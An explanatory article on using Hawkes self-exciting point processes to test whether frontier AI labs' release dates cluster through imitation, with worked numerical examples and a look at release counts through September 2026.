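# Hawkes processes and the timing of frontier AI releases: imitation, clustering and coordinated safety pauses

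## Release dates as events in time, and what clustering means

A Hawkes process is a statistical model in which each event temporarily raises the chance of further events. The standard example is an earthquake, which sets off aftershocks that can set off more aftershocks. A Hawkes process might also describe when competing AI companies release their most capable models. Rivals sometimes launch within days of one another, possibly because one launch prompts the next, but release dates can also cluster for several reasons that don't involve companies reacting to each other. Nobody appears to have published a Hawkes fit to these dates.

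Whether companies react to one another or just happen to launch at similar times matters for proposals to slow AI development. If they do react, a pause by one company could change what the others do, but otherwise it probably won't.

### Developers and releases

A frontier developer is a company training general-purpose AI models at or near the best current capability, but there is no agreed list of them. The summer edition of the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly assessment of safety practices by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, covered nine companies: Anthropic, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI, xAI and Z.ai. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that admits firms able to build or deploy such models at scale, lists six members on its *Membership* page. Only Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI appear on both lists. California's SB 53, reproduced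 in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), instead defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a broad-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting later fine-tuning.

Which companies count as "frontier" depends on how near the leading models they must be. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in November 2026 that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). A strict definition might therefore exclude the Chinese developers, while a loose one would include several. The choice affects any later count, since a longer list of companies produces more launches and so more launches close together.

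A release occurs on the date a developer makes a model available to users. A flagship is a developer's most capable model at the time of its release. Many releases are smaller or cheaper models, or modest updates.

Even with those definitions, the release date can be hard to pick. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a model called Claude Mythos Preview to a limited group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software. Anthropic later explained that it had wanted better safeguards against misuse before offering capabilities of that level to everyone. On June 9 it released Claude Fable 5 to the general public (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*) and gave Claude Mythos 5 to vetted partners. The two are the same underlying model, with some safeguards lifted in Mythos 5. Anthropic later suspended access to both, then restored it.

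A careless list could count four releases here: the preview, two launches in June and the restoration. Only the launch of Fable 5 gave the general public a new model. Of the other three, the preview is the hardest to exclude. California's SB 53 excludes from "deployment" any access that a developer gives mainly for building or evaluating the model, but Anthropic's partners were using the preview to secure real software, so it would probably count as a deployment under that law. This class of model arrived in April if limited previews count as releases, and in June if they don't. The same ambiguity applies to Mythos 5.2, which, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, is also open only to vetted organizations and shares its underlying model with the public Fable 5.2.

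It seems better to treat limited previews as separate events, because a rival's customers cannot switch to a model they cannot use. But a preview can alert competitors to what is coming, so anyone testing for reactions between companies should also record its date.

A training run comes earlier than either. Its long first stage is pretraining, in which the model learns from a very large body of data, and outsiders often don't know when it begins. A safety announcement is a dated public statement about a developer's safety practices or a restraint it has adopted. For example, on November 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed in an essay by its chief executive that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, noted that the delay did not change the availability of Anthropic's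 existing models. A calendar of releases would therefore not show the delay, perhaps for months. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that the essay also described a separate pause in model launches, which does directly affect release dates.

### Point processes, intensity and the Poisson process

A point process is a mathematical model of events in time. It treats each event as an instantaneous point on a line and describes how likely different patterns of points are. Rasmussen (2018), in *Lecture Notes*, gives earthquakes, accidents and arrivals at a computer server as examples. Extra information about an event, such as an earthquake's magnitude, is called a "mark." For AI releases, an obvious mark would be whether the model was a flagship.

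The central quantity is the intensity: the expected number of events per unit of time at a given moment, given what has happened so far. Over a very short stretch of time *dt* starting at time *t*,

$$\lambda^*(t)\,dt = \text{expected number of events between } t \text{ and } t+dt, \text{ given the history}.$$

The asterisk indicates that the intensity may depend on the history, meaning the times of all earlier events. Rasmussen shows that, under mild conditions, choosing an intensity determines the whole process. A modeler can therefore express a theory of how past launches affect future ones by specifying how the intensity depends on past launches.

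In a Poisson process, events arrive independently of one another, so an event yesterday doesn't change the chance of one today. The rate of events, called the intensity, doesn't depend on the history but may vary over time, as *Bayesian Analysis of Covariate-Driven Hawkes Processes with Application in Plant Epidemiology* (2026) states in its definitions.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the industry makes 24 releases a year, counting every version and not only flagships, and that they follow a Poisson process with a constant intensity of two per month. The expected number on any given day is then about 0.07, whatever happened the day before. The chance of seeing exactly *k* releases in a month is

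$$P(k) = \frac{e^{-2}\,2^k}{k!}.$$

This gives about a 14 percent chance of a month with no releases and about a 5 percent chance of a month with five or more. Over a year, the chance that at least one month has five or more releases is about 48 percent. The gaps between releases average 15 days, but 18 percent of them are shorter than three days, so about four times a year two releases would land less than three days apart. Commentators might well describe such a pair as a company answering its rival, even though this example assumes that no company responds to another.

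A Poisson process can serve as a starting point even though companies plan their launches carefully, because merging many unrelated schedules tends to produce something close to one. This holds even when each schedule is fairly regular. The approximation is rough with only a handful of developers, but it describes reasonably well how releases would be timed if companies ignored each other's launches.

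### Measuring clustering

The dispersion ratio is a simple way to compare a set of dates with that benchmark. It is the variance of the event counts in equal windows of time, divided by their mean. A constant-rate Poisson process has a ratio of 1 on average, because its counts have equal variance and mean. Evenly spaced events give a ratio below 1, and clustered events give a ratio above 1.

The three invented sequences in this table each contain 24 releases over twelve months, so the mean is two per month in every case.

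| Sequence | Releases in each month | Variance | Dispersion ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Random | 2, 3, 0, 1, 2, 5, 3, 2, 0, 3, 1, 2 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Clustered | 0, 0, 7, 1, 0, 0, 8, 2, 0, 0, 6, 0 | 9.6 | 4.8 |

(The variances divide by 11 rather than 12, the usual correction for a small sample.)

The random row has two empty months and a burst of five releases, and most people shown it alone would probably call it clustered. Rasmussen similarly compares three simulated sequences, each with roughly 100 points and the same average gap. The clustered sequence appears to have far fewer points than the other two because its points sit so close together.

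The ratio is unreliable for short records. Twelve monthly counts from a true Poisson process at this rate would give a ratio between roughly 0.35 and 2 in 95 years out of 100, so a value of 1.6 from a single year is weak evidence of clustering. The result also depends on the window. Regrouping the clustered row into three four-month blocks gives counts of 8, 10 and 6, and a ratio of 0.5. The same dates that looked heavily clustered by month now look more even than chance, because each block happens to contain exactly one burst. Anyone who reports a dispersion ratio for AI releases should therefore state the window they used, and preferably try several.

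### Four explanations of a bunch

Suppose that several developers release models within a couple of weeks. There are at least four explanations, and they can operate together.

The first explanation is chance. The Poisson example shows that releases from companies that ignore each other completely still bunch together more than intuition suggests. Chance can easily account for an occasional busy fortnight, but it is a poor explanation for a ratio like 4.8 sustained over a year.

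A rising overall rate can also raise the ratio. Suppose the industry averages one release a month in the first half of the year and three a month in the second, with every release independent of the others. The total is still about 24, but the dispersion ratio over the year is now about 1.5 on average, because the two halves have different rates. The releases still follow a Poisson process, but its rate isn't constant. An analyst can account for this by comparing the dates with a Poisson process whose rate also rises. That requires a judgment about how smooth the rise was, and an analyst who lets the rate vary freely enough can explain away any cluster.

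Common causes, meaning outside factors that move several developers' dates together, can also produce clusters without any developer reacting to another. A new generation of chips might reach several companies in the same quarter, or an industry conference might draw announcements into the same week. Government restrictions can also affect release dates. According to Anthropic's page for Mythos 5.2, the company restored access to Mythos 5 for some American organizations after export controls on the model ended. That case involved one company's model, but a rule that held back several companies and lifted on a single day would produce a striking cluster of launches without any imitation.

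Imitation is the fourth explanation, and the only one in which the launches affect each other. One developer's release or announcement affects whether or when a rival makes its own. The word is a little misleading, since the rival need not copy the product. It might rush out a model so as not to look behind, or hold one back for a week to avoid being overshadowed. Imitation can add a release that would not otherwise have happened, or it can be only pull-forward, in which a company makes a planned release earlier and the yearly total stays the same. A Hawkes process represents triggering by letting the intensity jump after each event and then fade.

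A high dispersion ratio is evidence against a constant-rate Poisson process, but it does not show whether growth, an outside factor or imitation caused the clustering.

The distinction matters for a pause because, almost by definition, one developer's restraint changes what its rivals do only under imitation. Suppose one developer normally makes 6 of the industry's 24 yearly releases and stops for a year. Under chance, growth or a common cause, its rivals still make about 18, on about the same dates, because its launches never affected theirs.

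Evidence that companies copy each other's launches does not necessarily show that they would copy each other's restraint. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a full halt as "infeasible and undesirable" and argues for pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of capabilities without stopping it. Amodei bases part of this case on a "Race to the Top," in which responsible behavior by one company leads others to match it. In this account, the main mechanism is recruitment: job candidates tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and those companies then take an interest in the practices. Amodei is describing the company he runs and its strategy, so the account deserves some caution, though the mechanism is plausible. The account also concerns safety practices in general rather than release dates. A rival could readily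 copy a practice that helps it hire and still decline to copy a six-week delay, which would lose it time against competitors that kept going.

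## How a Hawkes process works

Hawkes (1971) proposed the model in *Spectra of some self-exciting and mutually exciting point processes*, when statisticians had few theoretical models of clustered events. He suggested epidemics as one possible use, since existing cases make further cases more likely. Applied to AI releases, the model quantifies how many further releases each release triggers on average.

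### The intensity formula

In the most common version, the intensity at time *t* is

$$\lambda^*(t) = \mu + \sum_{t_i < t} \alpha\, e^{-\beta (t - t_i)}.$$

The baseline rate μ is the part of the intensity that does not depend on earlier events. For AI releases, it would cover the launches that companies make on their own schedules. Each *tᵢ* is the date of an earlier release, and the sum runs over all of them. The intensity jumps by α at each release, and β sets how quickly the jump fades. The function α*e*^(−βs), called the kernel, gives the size and duration of one release's effect, where *s* is the time since that release.

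The rest of this explanation uses one invented example. Suppose the industry makes 84 releases a year, or 0.230 a day, counting every version and not only flagships. Let μ be 0.138 a day, α 0.04 a day and β 0.1 per day. These values make the arithmetic easy and are not estimates. Each release immediately adds 0.04 to the daily rate. Half of that increase is gone after about seven days, and 95 percent after 30.

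Now suppose the calendar starts empty on day 0, and releases come on days 5, 10 and 25.

| Moment | Added by earlier releases | Intensity per day |
|---|---|---|
| Day 5, just before the release | 0 | 0.138 |
| Day 5, just after | 0.040 | 0.178 |
| Day 10, just before the release | 0.024 | 0.162 |
| Day 10, just after | 0.064 | 0.202 |
| Day 25, just before the release | 0.014 | 0.152 |
| Day 25, just after | 0.054 | 0.192 |
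| Day 30 | 0.033 | 0.171 |

Between days 5 and 10, the added 0.04 shrinks by a factor of *e*^(−0.5) to 0.024. The day-10 release raises this by another 0.04 to 0.064, which then shrinks by a factor of *e*^(−1.5) to 0.014 over fifteen days without a release. The intensity never reaches its long-run average of 0.230 because there are only three releases in these 25 days, compared with an average of nearly six.

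*Hawkes Models And Their Applications*, a review by Laub, Lee and colleagues (2024), describes the exponential kernel as by far the most common choice. Much of its appeal is convenience, because a single running total, the middle column of the table, contains everything about the past that affects the future. This shape is questionable for AI releases because it makes a response most likely immediately after a rival's launch, although a company might need weeks to get a model ready. Hawkes allowed for kernels that rise before they fall, and the 2024 review describes one. The results below for the average rate, the size of families and clustering over long windows hold for any kernel shape, but the figures for particular days and shorter windows depend on the exponential form.

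### Events as families

There is a second way to describe the same process, and it makes most of the results easier to see. In 1974 Hawkes and Oakes, in *A cluster process representation of a self-exciting process*, proved that every stationary self-exciting process with a finite rate is equivalent to a collection of family trees. ("Stationary" means that the statistical behavior doesn't drift over time.)

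The construction starts with baseline events, called immigrants, which arrive as a Poisson process at rate μ. Each immigrant produces a random number of direct offspring, at random delays that follow the shape of the kernel. The offspring produce their own offspring by the same rule until the family dies out. The full sequence of events is all of these families combined on one timeline.

The branching ratio *n* is the average number of direct offspring per event. It is the area under the kernel:

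$$n = \int_0^\infty \alpha\, e^{-\beta s}\, ds = \frac{\alpha}{\beta} = \frac{0.04}{0.1} = 0.4.$$

The number of direct offspring per release follows a Poisson distribution with mean 0.4. About 67 percent of releases trigger none, 27 percent trigger one, and 6 percent trigger two or more. The average delay between a release and its direct offspring is 1/β, or 10 days.

A family contains its founder, an average of *n* children, *n*² grandchildren and so on. As long as *n* is below 1, the average family size is

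$$1 + n + n^2 + n^3 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-n} = 1.67.$$

Families start at a rate of μ a day, and each contains 1/(1 − *n*) events on average, so the average rate of events is μ/(1 − *n*) = 0.138/0.6 = 0.230 a day. Over a year that is about 50 baseline releases and 34 triggered ones. The triggered share is 40 percent, the same as *n*. Laub, Taimre and Pollett (2015) show in *Hawkes Processes* that *n* is also the probability that a randomly chosen event was triggered by an earlier one. Researchers often read the branching ratio as the share of activity that a system generates internally.

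The dates alone don't show which releases belong to which family, so the model can give only probabilities. *Hawkes Processes Modeling, Inference and Control* (Lima, 2020) assigns each possible cause a probability equal to its share of the intensity at the moment of the event. Just before the day-10 release, the baseline contributed 0.138 of the 0.162 total and the day-5 release contributed 0.024. The day-10 release therefore had an 85 percent chance of being a baseline event and a 15 percent chance of having been triggered by the day-5 release. In a busier period, the chance that the day-5 release was the trigger would be lower, about 11 percent at the average intensity, because other recent releases could also have been the cause.

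This seems to me the most useful thing the family picture offers for AI releases.

 40 percent of launches can be reactions without any single pair, even one five days apart, being convincing evidence of a reaction.

### Clustering, and what happens as the branching ratio nears 1

Families make events cluster, and the dispersion ratio (the variance of event counts divided by their mean) measures how strongly. In a window of length *W* long enough to contain nearly every family in full, the number of families follows a Poisson distribution with mean μ*W*. Each family contributes *S* events, where *S* is its random size. The total number of events then has mean μ*W*·E[*S*] and variance μ*W*·E[*S*²], where E denotes an average, so the dispersion ratio is E[*S*²]/E[*S*].

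The average family size E[*S*] is already known to be 1/(1 − *n*). For E[*S*²], note that a family is its founder plus a Poisson number of smaller families, one for each direct offspring, so the same rule gives a variance of *n*·E[*S*²]. Because E[*S*²] equals the variance plus the square of the average,

$$E[S^2] = n\,E[S^2] + \frac{1}{(1-n)^2}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad E[S^2] = \frac{1}{(1-n)^3}.$$

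Dividing by E[*S*] gives a long-window dispersion ratio of 1/(1 − *n*)². In the example that is 1/0.36, or 2.78.

Hardiman and Bouchaud (2014), in *Branching ratio approximation for the self-exciting Hawkes process*, derived the same relation by a different route and turned it around to estimate the branching ratio: *n* is approximately 1 − √(mean/variance). This requires only event counts and no assumption about the shape of the kernel. The drawback is that a short window cuts families in two and so misses some of the clustering. The exact formula for finite windows in the 2024 review by Laub and colleagues shows how much this matters in the example, where the true branching ratio is 0.4:

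| Length of window | Expected dispersion ratio | Branching ratio it implies |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 1.33 | 0.13 |
| One month | 1.96 | 0.29 |
| Three months | 2.45 | 0.36 |
| One year | 2.70 | 0.39 |

Longer windows reduce the bias but leave fewer counts for calculating the variance. Hardiman and Bouchaud tested their method on simulated sequences of 4,500 windows, while a year of AI releases provides only 12 monthly windows. Twelve monthly counts from a Poisson process can have a variance-to-mean ratio as high as 2 by chance, so more than half of the one-year records from this Hawkes process would look compatible with no triggering.

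As *n* approaches 1, families get larger and last longer. With the same baseline of about 50 releases a year, a branching ratio of 0.9 would produce families averaging 10 releases, about 500 releases a year and a long-window dispersion ratio of 100. Offspring prolong a burst, so it decays at rate β − α rather than β, with a time scale of about 17 days in the example and 100 days when *n* is 0.9.

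At *n* = 1, each event triggers one more on average. The average family size is then infinite, and with a positive baseline the process has no steady average rate. *Minimax and adaptive inference for branching ratios under long memory* (Herrera-Marín, 2026) gives a branching ratio below 1 as the condition for a stationary process. Above 1, the expected rate grows exponentially. With β at 0.1 and *n* at 1.2, the expected rate would eventually double every 35 days, and no industry could sustain that growth in releases for long.

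### Earthquakes and trading

The model is most developed in seismology and finance. In seismology, an earthquake triggers others by changing the stress in the surrounding rock. The baseline represents earthquakes that no earlier shock in the model triggered. Seismologists generally prefer a kernel that fades much more slowly than an exponential, because aftershocks of a large earthquake can continue for ten years or more. Their models also let larger earthquakes trigger more aftershocks.

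In finance, the events are often trades or price changes. Traders and their algorithms trigger further events by reacting to one another, while the baseline represents reactions to outside news. Vladimir Filimonov and Didier Sornette estimated that one market's branching ratio rose from 30 percent in 1998 to 70 percent in 2007, according to the 2015 survey by Laub and colleagues. Researchers still dispute what such high values mean.

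AI releases resemble trading more than earthquakes, because one release is thought to trigger another through a competitor's decision. But a busy market can produce thousands of events in a day, far more than the 84 that the example industry produces in a year.

### Several developers

The formula so far treats all releases as one stream, so it can't distinguish a company following up its own launch from a rival responding to it. Hawkes's original paper already included a version for several streams. Developer *i* has its own intensity:

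$$\lambda_i^*(t) = \mu_i + \sum_j \sum_{t_{jk} < t} \alpha_{ij}\, e^{-\beta (t - t_{jk})},$$

where *t*ⱼₖ is the date of the *k*-th release by developer *j*, and αᵢⱼ is the jump that a release by *j* causes in the intensity of *i*. Dividing by β gives *n*ᵢⱼ, the average number of releases by *i* that one release by *j* directly triggers. These numbers form a matrix. Its diagonal holds each developer's effect on itself, and the other entries hold cross-excitation, the triggering of one developer's releases by another's.

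Suppose three invented developers, A, B and C, make the 84 releases between them:

| | Triggered per release by A | Per release by B | Per release by C | Baseline releases a year | All releases a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Releases by A | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 21.6 | 30 |
| Releases by B | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 16.5 | 30 |
| Releases by C | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 12.3 | 24 |

Developer B, for example, makes 16.5 baseline releases a year. A's 30 releases trigger another 6 (0.20 × 30), B's own releases trigger 1.5, and C's 24 trigger 6, for a total of 30. Each developer's total gives a similar equation, and solving the equations together gives Hawkes's general result for the average rates, (*I* − *N*)⁻¹**μ**, where *N* is the matrix of effects, *I* is the identity matrix and **μ** is the list of baseline rates.

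The process is stable if the largest eigenvalue of *N* is below 1. This eigenvalue serves as the branching ratio, the factor by which the expected number of events eventually grows or shrinks from one generation to the next. Every column in the table adds up to 0.4, so the largest eigenvalue is 0.4.

The process is stable when the matrix's largest eigenvalue is below 1, which can't always be judged from individual entries. Suppose each release by A triggers an average of 1.25 releases by B, each release by B triggers 0.5 by A, and neither company's releases trigger more of its own. One entry exceeds 1, but a round trip from A to B and back multiplies the expected number of releases by 0.625, so the chain dies out. Now suppose each release by either of two developers triggers an average of 0.6 more by the same developer and 0.6 by its rival. Every entry is below 1, but the largest eigenvalue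 is 1.2, so the process grows without limit.

Adding the three developers' intensities together gives exactly the single-stream example, with *n* = 0.4. A matrix with 0.4 along the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, in which each company follows up only its own launches, gives the same result. The pooled release dates would have identical statistics in both cases, even though rivals react to each other only in the first. An analyst studying imitation therefore has to track which company made each release.

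Doing so requires a lot of data. For nine companies, the number in the Future of Life Institute's index, the model needs 81 matrix entries, nine baselines and at least one decay rate. That is at least 91 unknowns, more than the 84 releases in a year. The 2015 survey by Laub and colleagues describes a similar difficulty with a model of crashes spreading between stock markets, which its developers could fit only to pairs of markets. Analysts can reduce the unknowns by assuming that most cross-effects are zero, or that all rivals affect one another equally, but the results then depend partly on that assumption.

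### Fitting the model to dates

The standard method of estimation is maximum likelihood, which looks for the parameter values that make the observed dates most probable. For releases at times *t*₁, …, *t*ₖ in a record of length *T*, the logarithm of the likelihood is

$$\log L = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \log \lambda^*(t_i) - \int_0^T \lambda^*(t)\, dt.$$

The sum is larger when the model's intensity is high at the times when releases happened. The integral is the expected number of releases over the whole record under the model, and subtracting it penalizes a model whose sum is large because its intensity is high all the time.

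For the releases on days 5, 10 and 25, the intensities just before each release were 0.138, 0.162 and 0.152, and their logarithms add up to −5.68. Subtracting the 5.01 releases expected under the model over the 30 days gives a log-likelihood of −10.69. A Poisson process with a constant rate of 0.1 a day has a log-likelihood of −9.91, so the same dates are about 2.2 times as likely under that model. The Hawkes process fits worse with these parameters because its expected number of releases is well above the three that occurred.

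To fit the model, a computer repeats this calculation for many values of μ, α and β and keeps the values that fit best. A fitted Hawkes process can never score worse than a fitted constant-rate Poisson process, because a Hawkes process with α set to zero is a constant-rate Poisson process. The analyst therefore has to check whether the improvement is larger than the extra parameters would produce by chance.

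Computing the likelihood directly involves every pair of events, so the work grows with the square of their number. In *Maximum likelihood estimation of Hawkes' self-exciting point processes*, Ozaki (1979) avoided this for the exponential kernel by updating a running total from each event to the next, much as in the hand calculation above. This shortcut matters for large financial records, but 84 releases form only 3,486 pairs, so either method is fast.

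Small samples are the main difficulty in fitting a Hawkes process to AI releases. The 2015 survey reports that maximum likelihood estimates from small samples can be substantially biased, can have several different "best" values and can depend heavily on the chosen kernel. It quotes Filimonov and Sornette, who call fitting a Hawkes process "akin to an excursion within a minefield." *Scaling Hawkes Processes* (2026) adds that in some models that include location as well as time, the likelihood can be nearly flat around its maximum, which makes the maximum hard to find with common search methods.

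Slow reactions are also hard to identify, because a launch triggered by another eight months earlier looks much like a baseline event. Herrera-Marín proves that this limits what any method can learn when the kernel has a long tail. Halving the typical error requires about four times as much data for ordinary short-memory models, but more than eight times as much in the worst case for the long-memory kernels in the proof. An analyst can avoid the problem by assuming that reactions fade within weeks, but a short record makes that assumption hard to check.

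The standard model doesn't allow two events at exactly the same moment, but releases recorded only by date can coincide. If 84 releases were scattered at random over a year, nearly ten pairs would fall on the same day on average. Financial researchers had a similar problem with trades recorded only to the second. Some added random fractions of a second to separate the trades, and a later analysis found that this biased the estimates of α and β. For AI releases, it seems better to record the hour of each launch where possible, or to use a version of the model that works with daily counts.

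### Checking the fit

Even the best parameters may describe the dates badly. The usual check, time rescaling, uses the fitted intensity to stretch busy periods and compress quiet ones. If the model is right, the events on this new time scale form a Poisson process with a rate of 1. The procedure has four steps:

1. Fit the model and calculate its intensity over the whole record.
2. Integrate the intensity from each release to the next. The result is the number of releases the model expected in that gap.
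3. Compare these rescaled gaps with an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, either on a plot or with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest difference between two cumulative distributions.
4. Check that long and short rescaled gaps follow one another in no particular pattern.

In the example, the rescaled gaps are 0.69 from the start of the record to day 5, 0.85 from day 5 to day 10, and 2.57 from day 10 to day 25. The last gap is long, but about 8 percent of gaps from a correct model would be at least that long, so it does not justify rejecting the model.

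The simplest form of this check is too lenient because the analyst has already fitted the parameters to the same dates. *Hawkes Processes with Variable Length Memory* (2025), which applies the model to neurons, describes a remedy that combines random subsets of repeated recordings, but there is only one history of AI releases. The procedure in *Hawkes process with a diffusion-driven baseline* (2025) is more promising here because it needs only a single record. It adds a random correction to the rescaled gaps to account for the estimated parameters. In simulations, *Asymptotically distribution-free goodness-of-fit testing for point processes* (2025) found substantial advantages in a test that also allows for uncertainty in the estimated parameters.

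However, no correction makes a short record more informative. With 84 rescaled gaps, the ordinary Kolmogorov–Smirnov test rejects a model at the 5 percent level only if the two distributions differ by about 15 percentage points at some value. A Hawkes process and a Poisson process with a changing rate could both pass the test.

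## Do releases cluster more than chance would produce?

Releases mostly don't cluster more than chance would produce, judging by the dated lists available so far. They have become much more frequent, and any method that doesn't account for this growth can confuse it with clustering. Monthly counts of launches by the largest American companies have been slightly more even than chance would produce. The main evidence for clustering is from September 2026, when rivals twice launched within about a day of each other. How surprising that month looks depends heavily on which releases an analyst counts.

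### What the lists count

The highest annual totals come from counting every public version. Keenable's *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4* (2026), a report generated by an AI research tool, gives 21 releases in 2023, 55 in 2024 and 84 in 2025. The average gap between releases fell from 17.4 days in 2023 to 4.3 in 2025. These figures come from the public Top Frontier LLMs Release Tracker, which covers ten developers and leaves out fine-tuned variants, image and audio models, and research checkpoints. Keenable warns that the automatic extraction may contain errors, so the totals could be slightly off.

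Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, publishes a list that is more useful here because it dates each model. The list runs from February 2023 to August 13, 2026 and includes only models with a score on Epoch's index of general capability. Several entries can belong to one launch, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna, all dated July 9, 2026. Counting only OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, with at most one launch per company per day, gives 10 launches in 2023, 23 in 2024 and 33 in 2025. Two Llama 4 models dated a day apart also count as one launch. The median gap between launches fell from 22 days in 2023 to 12 in 2024 and 7 in 2025, and was 8 in the first seven months of 2026.

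Counts of flagship releases are much lower, and they differ. SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026) counts 44 major releases by five developers from the start of 2023 to June 2026, including 17 in the last four quarters. It excludes "point releases," or minor upgrades, but its examples of major releases include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, so the boundary isn't obvious. It also says Meta had shipped no frontier model since April 2025, although Epoch lists Meta's Muse Spark on April 8, 2026.

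*平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026), from the Chinese AI news outlet 新智元, counts 14 flagships from OpenAI and Anthropic in the first 265 days of 2026. That is about 19 a year, compared with SwiftAlerts' June figure of 11 a year for the same two companies. It also counts at least 28 flagships from ten Chinese developers, which brings the combined pace to about one every six days.

| Source | What it counts | Number |
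|---|---|---|
| Keenable | All public versions, ten developers | 84 in 2025 |
| Epoch AI | Launches of scored models, five American companies | 33 in 2025 |
| SwiftAlerts | Major releases, five developers | 17 in the year to June 2026 |
| 新智元 | Flagships, OpenAI and Anthropic | 14 in 265 days of 2026 |
| 新智元 | Flagships, with ten Chinese developers added | At least 42 in 265 days of 2026 |

The chance calculations below use two cases: 84 releases a year, counting every version, and 20 flagships a year.

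### Growth can pass for triggering

The tracker's three annual counts have a mean of 53.3 and a variance of 994, so their dispersion ratio is 18.6, far above the Poisson value of 1. Hardiman and Bouchaud's formula, which assumes a constant baseline, turns this into a branching ratio:

$$n \approx 1 - \sqrt{\frac{53.3}{994}} = 0.77.$$

A rising release rate explains the same counts without any triggering, although this result, read literally, would mean that earlier releases triggered 77 percent of all releases. A straight line that rises by 31.5 releases a year comes within two releases of each count. Independent releases would usually fit less closely, since chance alone typically moves a count of 53 by about seven. Three counts are too few for the close fit to prove much, but they give no reason to prefer triggering. A rising rate could also explain Epoch's annual totals of 10, 23 and 33,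 which have a dispersion ratio of 6.0 and would give a branching ratio of 0.59 under the formula.

The baseline could plausibly rise for several reasons. SwiftAlerts mentions more funding, better management and a decision to ship more often. 新智元 cites Anthropic's figures on automation, which put the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude could lead at 26 percent in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. Companies may also ship more often because their rivals do. Annual totals can't separate this slow mutual pressure from growth that would have happened anyway.

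### How much bunching chance produces

If releases follow a Poisson process at 84 a year, or 0.230 a day, the chance that the next one arrives within a day is 1 − *e*^(−0.230), or about 21 percent. About 17 releases a year would therefore be followed by another within a day. At 20 flagships a year, the same calculation gives about one.

Bursts of four are more sensitive to the rate. If a three-day window contains *m* releases on average, the chance of four or more is

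$$P(\ge 4) = 1 - e^{-m}\left(1 + m + \frac{m^2}{2} + \frac{m^3}{6}\right).$$

With 84 releases a year, *m* is 0.69 and the probability is about 0.0055. A year has about 122 separate three-day windows, so an average of 0.67 windows a year would contain such a burst.

| Expected from chance alone | 84 releases a year | 20 flagships a year |
|---|---|---|
| Releases followed by another within a day | 17 a year | 1 a year |
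| Three-day windows with four or more, windows fixed in advance | 0.67 a year | 0.003 a year |
| Bursts of four or more in any three consecutive days | 1.4 a year | 0.008 a year |

The last row is the fairer comparison for a burst that someone noticed after it happened, because nobody chose the window in advance and a fixed window misses any burst that straddles its edge. Even this row is somewhat too low, since companies mostly launch on working days and the same number of releases therefore falls on fewer days.

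The release rate is about four times higher in the first column than in the second, but bursts of four are about 180 times more common, because a burst requires several releases to coincide. A modest disagreement about what counts as a release therefore leads to a very large one about whether a burst was a coincidence.

### The first week of September 2026

On Tuesday, September 1, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. On Wednesday, Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 and Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash. On Thursday, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. This sequence comes from IT之家's *科技巨头密集更新AI模型，“模型疲劳”问题凸显* (2026), a Chinese account of a report by the American broadcaster CNBC. Ahmed Abbasi, a professor at the University of Notre Dame, said the timing was no coincidence. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told CNBC all the companies were speeding up, partly because everyone was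 back from summer vacation.

Altman's explanation is a common cause, not imitation. It predicts a summer lull followed by a busy September, but Epoch's list shows little sign of either in earlier years. From 2023 to 2025, the five American companies averaged 1.7 launches a month in July and August, 2.0 in September, and 1.8 across all months. July 2026 had five launches. Vacations may still have delayed particular models, but they don't seem to have affected the totals much.

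How surprising the week was depends on which releases are counted. At 84 releases a year, chance would produce four in three days about once or twice a year. At 20 flagships a year, it would do so about once in 130 years, but that figure applies only if all four launches were flagships, and they probably weren't. Noah Faro, the technology lead at an AI finance startup, described most of the Anthropic, Meta and Google updates as point releases, unlike GPT-6 Astra. If Astra was the only flagship, there was no cluster. If Fable 5.1 was also a flagship, there were two flagships two days apart, and chance would produce a gap that short about twice a year.

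Even people who followed the week closely counted its releases differently. *Big 5 AI Vendor Roundup* (Tauschek and Wong, 2026) listed three frontier vendors with major releases and left out Meta. A university in Abu Dhabi also released a family of open models, K2 Horizon, on the Thursday, which would add a fifth developer. *‘New and Improved’ in AI Models, Anthropic, OpenAI & Google. ARD #154* (Parekh, 2026) explained that Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are one model under two names, as Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were, so they could count as one release or two. The count for the week could therefore be anywhere from one release to at least six.

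The date of Astra's release is also uncertain. *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (Ruberry, 2026) reported the start of a gradual launch on September 3. *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra* (Hall, 2026) reported that a day later OpenAI was extending access to business customers and to subscribers on its $100 and $200 monthly plans. Dating the release from this wider access would lengthen the burst to four days.

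A second group of releases followed on September 22, when OpenAI and Anthropic released cheaper models within hours of each other (Nolan, 2026, *What AI slowdown?*). xAI had released Grok 4.7 just before. Press accounts often describe such launches as responses to one another, which is a claim about the companies' motives as well as the dates.

Lazzaro (2024), in *The furious pace of AI model releases underscores AI's rapid progress*, noted that several companies released models within a few days in September 2024. The tracker recorded 55 releases that year. At that rate, about eight of them would fall within a day of another release by chance alone.

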